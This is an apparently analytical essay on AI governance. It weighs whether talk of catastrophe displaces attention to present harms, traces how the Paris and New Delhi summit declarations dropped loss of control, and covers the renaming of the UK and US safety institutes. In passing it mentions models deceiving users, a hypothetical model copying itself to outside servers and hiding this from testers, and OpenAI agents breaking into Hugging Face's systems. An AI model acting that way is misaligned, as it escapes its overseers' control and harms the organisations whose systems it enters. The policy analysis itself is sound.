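Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. Talk of catastrophe then doubles the total to 20 hours, 8 of which go to catastrophic risk. Present harms now get 12 hours, more than before, although their share has fallen from 100% to 60%. A critic who looks at the share and a defender who looks at the hours will disagree about whether present harms have lost attention. The critic would also be right about the hours if the total grew by less than the time spent on catastrophic risk. If it had grown by only 5 hours, present harms would have been left with 7.

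Swoboda and colleagues judged the argument that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. That seems right, but it also weakens their case, because if ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, attention to present harms could have grown but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. They also allow for some trade-offs. For example, a government worried about bias might make developers clean up their training data, which might do nothing about extinction. Uuk, a co-author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, so the verdict doesn't come from a neutral party.

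Other defenders dispute the idea that the two concerns compete for a fixed total of attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) responded to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He granted that time and money are finite, and took this as a reason to study short-term and long-term risks together and avoid wasteful specialisation. The post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, published on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that worries clash only when solving one makes another worse, and that present harms and existential risks don't clash in this way. Both arguments concern what a sensible government could do, but an official who supports two compatible bills and has time to draft only one may still have to choose between them.

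The critics' claim is empirical, and the evidence it needs depends on what they think is being displaced, which could be public concern, news coverage, funding or law-making. People might stay just as worried about bias, for example, while a minister reassigns the staff who work on it.

### Public concern

The best evidence concerns the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

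The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings, with P values in brackets. A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69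 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted the P values because with so many tests a few will be low by chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
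| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

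The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample in Study 3 and the drop disappeared, so it was probably noise. But half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so an effect confined to Britain is still possible. The paper's title is also a little stronger than its finding, which was that the evidence for distraction was not consistent. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

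Rating scales also let a person give bias and extinction nine out of ten each, whereas a minister has to divide one budget between them. And reading five headlines and answering questions straight afterwards is a weak imitation of months of alarming news. Even so, there is now a large body of evidence against critics' claim that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias. That evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim that it changes what ministers and funders do, because Hoes and Gilardi tested neither group.

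### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on a late 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI catastrophe. Its author checked the distraction claim against trends in attention and funding. The author worked in AI governance, nearer to the safety camp than the ethics camp, and was open about this.

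Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics had risen since existential risk became big news that spring, and prominent AI ethics researchers had gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The author also modeled how interest in existential risk affected searches for other topics, and found that most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Searches about copyright still rose over the whole period, so a topic can gain attention overall while losing some to another.

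The model assumes that nothing unobserved drives interest in both subjects. This is surely false, as the author admitted, because one widely read article about AI can send people searching for both.

The author found that the Ford Foundation had awarded the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It had also renewed its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, with $1.1 million over two years. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make an immediate collapse in funding very implausible, but they cover only a few campaigning organisations over a few months, and foundations can take longer than that to change their minds. They also exclude government research budgets.

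### Messages that fail to mobilise

The forum post suggests that attention to extinction may also draw attention to other AI harms. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wanted to know how to get people to act, found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages don't move the public much. They accept that AI could cause extinction, and their organisations, the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, work on campaigns and policy.

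In October 2025, a survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it was fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

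This method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message may still move some people. Saying that you'd sign a petition is also easier than signing it. The search data are consistent with the ranking, though. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

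They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The third may be weaker now, because the test took place nine months before the Hugging Face breach, when campaigners had far fewer examples to cite.

The 2026 post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the largest protest that the campaign group PauseAI had ever held, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than going to London, so the gap in concern is probably smaller than the gap in numbers. The post also reports, from Seismic's surveys, that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to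 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote that this concern was holding steady at around 60%. Neither figure is strong evidence until someone explains the difference.

If extinction messages interest few people, they can't have taken much public attention from anything else. They can't have brought much attention to bias or privacy either, so the finding is about equally strong evidence against the charge that they distract from present harms and the optimistic reply that they draw attention to them.

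### News coverage

Journalists have written far more about present harms than about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported some negative effect of AI. An article could fall into several categories. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% and existential risk in 7.24%.

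The environment appeared in only 1.86%. The argument that talk of extinction has hidden present harms is therefore stronger for the water and energy use of data centres than for bias, at least in the press.

The team sorted the articles with a language model, GPT-4o, which was only moderately accurate. They also lost most of the articles they had found, many to paywalls. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, used different categories and placed 20.0% of American articles in one for safety failures and limitations. That category ranges from weak chatbot guardrails to human extinction, so the result doesn't contradict the lower figure.

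Neither study tracks coverage month by month, so an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in 2023 when coverage of extinction displaced everything else. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion pieces in Sweden, does examine change over time. It finds that the emphasis on short-term risks grew after the release of ChatGPT and that long-term risk did not feature much. However, the sample was small, and Sweden did not host the summit.

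### Ministers, parliaments and budgets

The share of debate that parliaments give to AI does not appear to be fixed. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, reports that AI took up 1.06% of substantive debate in 2023 and 1.70% in 2026. The part of AI debate that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all debate devoted to AI and work tripled, from about 0.19% to 0.57%. Other AI subjects also grew, from about 0.87% to 1.13%, so the added share came from subjects other than AI. Some speeches on work were about productivity and skills rather than harm, and speeches do not measure legislation, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of catastrophe has displaced discussion of workers.

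American lawmakers have also kept working on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, records that a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and another on election deepfakes. Leach is more troubled by the choice of witnesses, most of whom came from the technology industry.

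For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of 18 committees that American states set up to study AI. They found that the committees consistently emphasised benefits over risks and often discussed risks only superficially. In these states, enthusiasm for AI seems to take up more of officials' attention than fear of it does.

The Bletchley summit is still the critics' strongest example, because its time was limited and the hours spent on loss of control could not be spent on credit scoring. It is less clear that present harms received less attention overall. Sunak might not have held a summit at all without the fear of catastrophe, and officials had said that other forums would deal with bias and job losses. To show that attention to present harms fell, critics would have to show that those forums did less as a result of the summit's focus.

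The evidence on budgets is thin. None of these researchers compared what a government spent on, say, investigating biased hiring software before and after it founded a safety institute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, lists institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as questions that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open. The removal of bias from the UK institute's remit doesn't settle the matter, because it came in 2025 with a turn towards security and talk of extinction probably didn't cause it.

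Talk of catastrophe seems most likely to draw expert staff away from present harms. Governments can hold another debate or raise a budget fairly quickly, but they can't quickly train people who know how to test an AI model. If a ministry has ten such people and assigns eight to bioweapons and loss of control, it has two left for everything else, however worried the public is about bias.

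## The charge that later summits dropped loss of control

AI ethics critics thought loss of control took up too much of the Bletchley summit. AI safety critics think governments dropped the subject at the later summits in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).

The critics argue that governments named loss of control as a danger at Bletchley, that the Paris and New Delhi declarations omit it, that this omission changes what governments do, and that the danger was growing throughout. Readers can check the first two claims against the declarations. The fourth looks much stronger than it did in early 2025, because AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. The third is hard to establish, because a government can ignore a danger it has named or work on one it never mentions in public.

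### What the declarations contain

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration wrote of "unintended issues of control", which means the same thing as "loss of control", though they didn't use that phrase. Six months later, in the Seoul texts, which the Australian government reprinted together, national leaders mentioned only a "broad range of risks". A day after that, ministers described models that might "evade human oversight". So the charge's first premise, that the early summits raised loss of control, holds, even though the leaders themselves didn't mention it at Seoul.

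The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, uses the word "risks" once, in the promise on information integrity. The signatories also noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made at earlier summits, and some of those commitments concern severe risks. This is at most a very indirect reference to loss of control.

The New Delhi declaration contains even less about risk. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" don't appear in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The endorsing countries noted that it "remains important" to understand "the potential security aspects" of AI, without calling them risks. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), reported that the declaration struck a cautious tone on dangers ranging from surveillance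 to devastating new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these dangers.

The table compares these texts with the later Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, available as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Text | Wording on loss of control | Other dangers covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | Misuse, cyberattacks, biotechnology, bias, privacy |
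| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | None | A "broad range of risks", unspecified |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Models that "evade human oversight" | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Information integrity, inequality, market concentration |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | Pressure on energy and natural resources |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Loss of control" and "AI control incidents" | Cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse |

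The second premise is therefore correct. Officials had also settled both texts that left out loss of control before the delegates arrived. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft of the Paris statement, dated 30 January 2025, that was identical to the final version. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that officials circulated six days before the summit opened. Its security paragraph is the same as the one in the final text, so nothing said in New Delhi about dangerous AI changed it.

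The missed deadline for risk thresholds matters more than the missing phrase. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals for these thresholds ready before the Paris summit. Their list of severe risks included models that evade oversight, so this was the closest governments had come at a summit to practical work on loss of control. Transformer pointed out that the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan to develop them.

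### What companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

The change was larger in the promises that companies made alongside the declarations. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and check how close its models were to crossing them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit.

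At New Delhi, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help officials understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to improve their testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen among the participants, alongside global companies.

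Suppose a company finds that its new model can copy itself to outside servers and hide this from its testers, and that this crosses the company's own threshold. Under the Seoul terms, the company has to fix the problem or withhold the model. Under the New Delhi terms, it could release the model as long as it reported how customers were using it and tested it in more languages.

*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called this a "retreat" but conceded that the Seoul summit had achieved little in practice. Several signatories still hadn't published the frameworks they had promised, and companies had been uneven about transparency and outside testing. A year earlier, *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, was more positive and found that many of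 the companies had complied.

Like the Paris and New Delhi declarations, the Seoul promises don't name loss of control, another gap the comparison tends to hide. Companies promised to deal with "severe risks" but could decide for themselves what those were, so a company whose framework covered only bioweapons could claim to have kept its word.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) defended the New Delhi commitment on multilingual testing, calling it the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy. Such testing also has some value for safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. But a company can fully meet the commitment without having a plan for a model that resists correction.

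### The objections to Paris

The safety camp began criticizing the Paris statement before anyone had signed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned on AI safety, read the leaked draft and called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, complained that it offered only platitudes and nothing concrete on government testing.

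The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement. Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* reports that the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said afterwards that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards and that this weakness had led countries to refuse. His explanation fits Britain's refusal but not that of the United States. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and would probably have liked a tougher text even less.

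Yoshua Bengio, who had just published the first *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that the timescale of AI's major risks required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Axios quoted his post in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called Paris a missed opportunity. In a statement on behalf of the company, he cited the scientific report on "loss of control" scenarios and Anthropic's own evidence that models could deceive users and pursue unintended goals. He wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to measure dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. This is the most specific of the Paris objections, because a government could have acted on it right away. But the first of his three complaints was that the summit had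 done too little to keep democracies ahead in AI, and someone who worries mainly about loss of control might not welcome a faster race.

### The objections to New Delhi

The response a year later was quieter, perhaps because expectations had fallen. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, told Nolan (2026) that people in the corridors had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" with greater urgency than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

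IAPS also contrasted the declaration with the speeches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI could arrive within five years. The governments then endorsed a declaration that doesn't mention frontier AI. Either the executives were wrong about the technology, and ministers might have asked them to justify their forecasts, or the declaration left out the most important thing its drafters had heard.

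Russell was much milder about New Delhi than he had been about Paris. He told Nolan that having any commitments at all was "a good sign" and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. In Dawn's report, he called the summit's commitments "not completely inconsequential". He seems to have judged Paris by what Bletchley and Seoul had started, but by New Delhi he was considering whether there was anything left to build on. Very little in the New Delhi texts points towards a binding agreement on safety, though, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

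### The replies

Summit declarations aren't legally binding, and one reply to the charge is that their omissions therefore hardly matter. But the Bletchley Declaration wasn't binding either, so anyone who considers its 2023 wording an achievement can't also consider the loss of that wording trivial.

Another reply to the charge is that the scientific work continued. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD worked on Bengio's report, which was published on 29 January 2025 to inform the Paris discussions. The second edition came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit. Governments therefore kept backing an assessment that covers loss of control in detail while they signed declarations that don't mention it. This is good evidence against the claim that governments stopped studying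 the danger, but weaker evidence that ministers were listening. Security analysts at the Royal United Services Institute recalled in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisers had confined discussion of the report to a back room.

A third reply is that a broader agenda brought in more countries. Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley, 58 at Paris and at least 87 at New Delhi, including both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. For many governments, access to AI is a more immediate problem than control of it, and they had little reason to attend a meeting about models they couldn't afford to build. The gain at Paris was smaller than the totals suggest, because some countries that had signed at Bletchley did not sign there. These included the United States and Britain and, according to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey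 and the Philippines.

Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, they look for the smallest common denominator and often end up with platitudes. Still, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United States had all accepted a sentence about control in 2023. It seems unlikely that a similar sentence would have driven away most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text.

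MacCarthy (2025) replied most directly, arguing that leaving the subject out was an improvement. His title, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, came from Tegmark's complaint that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, said policymakers had adopted the vague term "AI safety" to placate people with science-fiction fears while working on real risks. He listed three: help for amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and more powerful cyberattacks. He thought governments could concentrate on these once existential risk was off the agenda.

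The Paris statement doesn't support this. It covers disinformation, under the name of information integrity, but not weapons or cyberattacks. The signatories dropped two of the three risks MacCarthy considered real, along with the one he considered imaginary. His distinction is also harder to defend after the break-ins of 2026, which were both cyberattacks and failures of control.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the text a "welcome shift" from talk of existential threats to common concerns such as human rights, sustainability and the future of work. But they considered the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

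### Ethics groups disliked both summits too

Most of the prominent ethics groups were not happy with the Paris and New Delhi summits, which suggests that the safety camp did not lose because the ethics camp won.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies corporate power in AI, attended the Paris summit as delegates. They supported the French plan for public interest AI but warned that a falsely urgent "arms race" was about to eclipse it. Amodei wanted democracies to win a similar race. Kak and Myers West also objected that the agenda offered displaced workers retraining but no say over how employers use AI, that it presented AI as a tool for sustainability while data centres strained the climate, and that it gave military AI a prominent place.

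AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, saw progress in having AI's environmental impact on the agenda. But in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp accused the hosts of copying the "bigger-is-better" mentality of the large technology companies. The French government had launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI whose founding document stressed that none of its promises were binding, and AlgorithmWatch thought it was for show. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement didn't "adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" that researchers already knew about.

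New Delhi drew harsher criticism. In Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas said the summits had "time and again proven largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection of rights. Amnesty also objected partly because India was the host. It had found that an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana shut thousands of people out of benefits such as food and housing support, and Guevara Rosas said praise for India's technology had obscured such cases. India's Internet Freedom Foundation wrote that the summit promised "little more than spectacle", according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Kak dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises" and thought American support for it showed whose agenda it served, a charge of industry capture.

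Some groups did welcome the change of subject. In *Trust in What We See* (2026), WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, was glad that India had moved from catastrophic risk to development, but added that a development framing without human rights was incomplete. After the summit, the Latin American group Derechos Digitales (2026) noted that the results didn't mention human rights.

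These reactions also bear on the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hardly any official talk of catastrophe remained at Paris, and the statement there did cover work, energy and market concentration. But the New Delhi declaration omits bias, surveillance and unfair dismissal as well as loss of control, and gives most of its space to adoption and growth. Two summits with different hosts aren't a controlled experiment, but they show that removing loss of control from a text doesn't guarantee that present harms will take its place.

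### Did the omission change what governments did?

Governments can drop a danger from declarations, meeting agendas, budgets or laws. The safety camp's evidence covers only declarations and agendas, but its third premise requires evidence about budgets and laws.

The evidence that later summits dropped loss of control from their agendas is fairly strong. One of Bletchley's eight roundtables was on loss of control, and a minister chaired it. In Paris, Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for the French government, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Companies and researchers presented safety frameworks and security threats at events they had hastily organised themselves in hotels around the city. CSIS counted around 100 side events over ten days, some specifically on loss of human control. The danger was therefore discussed, but mostly without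 the ministers who could act on it. Brakel says the same happened in New Delhi.

Critics would find it harder to show that the omission affected funding. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, and India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. This money, largely from companies, was for data centres and other infrastructure, and might have been committed even if the declarations had included a long paragraph on loss of control. Safety research was already a "tiny fraction" of investment before the Paris summit began, as Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) noted. Critics would need to identify a government that cut its research on control after the declarations omitted the subject, and the objections to Paris and New Delhi include no such example.

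No summit has created a binding duty, so a statement that omits loss of control removes no legal obligation. In February 2025, European governments signed a summit statement that did not mention loss of control. That August, the EU's AI Act began requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of those risks.

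The text of the EU AI Act weakens that objection to the third premise. Its preamble, which legislators finished in 2024, describes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the exact wording of the Bletchley Declaration, which had thus entered binding law within months. The drafters might have covered the danger anyway, since European politicians had been debating powerful models throughout 2023. But the shared wording suggests that a nonbinding declaration can matter by giving lawmakers language that many governments have already accepted. The Paris and New Delhi declarations contain no language on control for lawmakers to use.

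The lapsed Seoul thresholds are the other good evidence for the premise. Even here, the French government's desire for a summit about investment and adoption would explain both the missed deadline and the absence of "loss of control" from the statement. The omission was probably a symptom of those priorities, and adding the phrase would not have produced the thresholds.

So the premise is true of agendas, plausible for future law, and unproven for budgets. The usual version of the charge, that governments abandoned the problem, goes well beyond this evidence, though ministers did lose a year and a half when they could have been preparing for it together.

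### Loss of control returns in autumn 2026

Loss of control came up again after the break-ins. King Charles met the heads of AI companies that autumn, and the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron, the French president who had hosted the 2025 summit, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

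Its signatories used the phrase "loss of control", which the earlier declarations had avoided. They promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also wanted faster sharing of information about serious "AI control incidents". They listed the Seoul company commitments among the efforts they were building on, but not Macron's own 2025 summit or the New Delhi summit.

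The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Canada and Sierra Leone, and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Seven of the nine governments on the Dutch list had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't contain the word "risk", in February. They therefore accepted that text and one about loss of control within nine months.

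CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The wording supports them. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Such mechanisms would have helped with the OpenAI agents once the company had noticed them. But the promise doesn't cover a model that has copied itself to someone else's servers, the case that most worries people who fear loss of control. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

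Even so, the Paris Call is more useful on this subject than either summit declaration. It includes secure channels for whistleblowers, and developers accepted that outside evaluators should test their models where appropriate. But it leaves out bias, discrimination and workers' rights, so ethics groups could fairly say that governments had addressed the safety camp's concerns but not theirs.

This sequence counts against the strongest version of the third premise. The Paris and New Delhi declarations did not mention control, but Macron still convened a meeting about it after AI agents had attacked real organisations. Events changed the official wording sooner than the earlier omission had changed policy. This offers little reassurance to the safety camp, which mainly fears an event that would leave governments no time to respond.

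On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He asked for a framework on AI risks in general, so countries would still have to negotiate whether it covers loss of control. Those negotiations would include the United States, whose delegation had rejected global governance of AI outright in February, and dozens of governments that had joined the summits mainly to get access to the technology.

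## The renamed institutes and the charge of security capture

In the year between the Paris and New Delhi summits, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of the bodies that test advanced AI models. Critics suspected security capture, meaning that defence, intelligence and policing officials were now deciding which AI dangers counted and narrowing AI risk policy to their own priorities.

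Governments have a legitimate interest in security, and pursuing it isn't capture. Somebody has to test whether a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and a health ministry would want that test too. A civilian laboratory can't easily run it alone, because much of the knowledge needed to judge the model's answers is secret. It starts to look like capture when a danger drops off the official list because no security body is responsible for it, even though the evidence for it is no weaker. It also looks like capture when agencies that want to use a technology decide whether it is fit for use.

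### New names in London and Washington

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name AI Security Institute better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and continue to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

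Officials gave inconsistent accounts of how much had changed. The UK government wrote in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI. Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said national security would "continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on". According to Raywood, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also told the press that its focus "from the start has been on security".

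The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalls Rishi Sunak's promise when he founded the institute that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Crime and security were already part of that remit, so the main change on paper was the removal of bias. Kyle could make this change with a speech and a letter because the institute had no basis in law. The government had said in January 2025 that it intended to give the institute a legal basis, but a year later it had still published no AI safety legislation, according to the House of Lords Library.

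On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The old institute had concentrated on understanding and defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Lutnick wanted the new one to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would also look for malign foreign influence spread through adversaries' AI systems. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described it as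 industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing (NIST, 2025).

Lutnick also complained, in remarks reported by CIO Dive, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint was odd, because he was giving the body a list of risks drawn almost entirely from national security. He seems to have accepted security as a reason to test models but not to regulate American companies.

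| Institute | Original remit | Remit after the renaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Bias, misinformation and wider social effects; crime and security; AI becoming autonomous; how well safeguards work | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; risks from "the models themselves"; bias and freedom of speech excluded |
| US | Understanding and defining AI's risks; guidance on reducing them | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons; foreign influence through adversaries' systems; point of contact for companies |

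American observers disagreed about what the change meant. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Both could be right, since a body can keep its staff and its tests for dangerous capabilities while its minister changes what the results are used for. The group also had a reason to sound pleased in public, because a new administration hostile to regulation might have closed the institute.

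### Bias and the British remit

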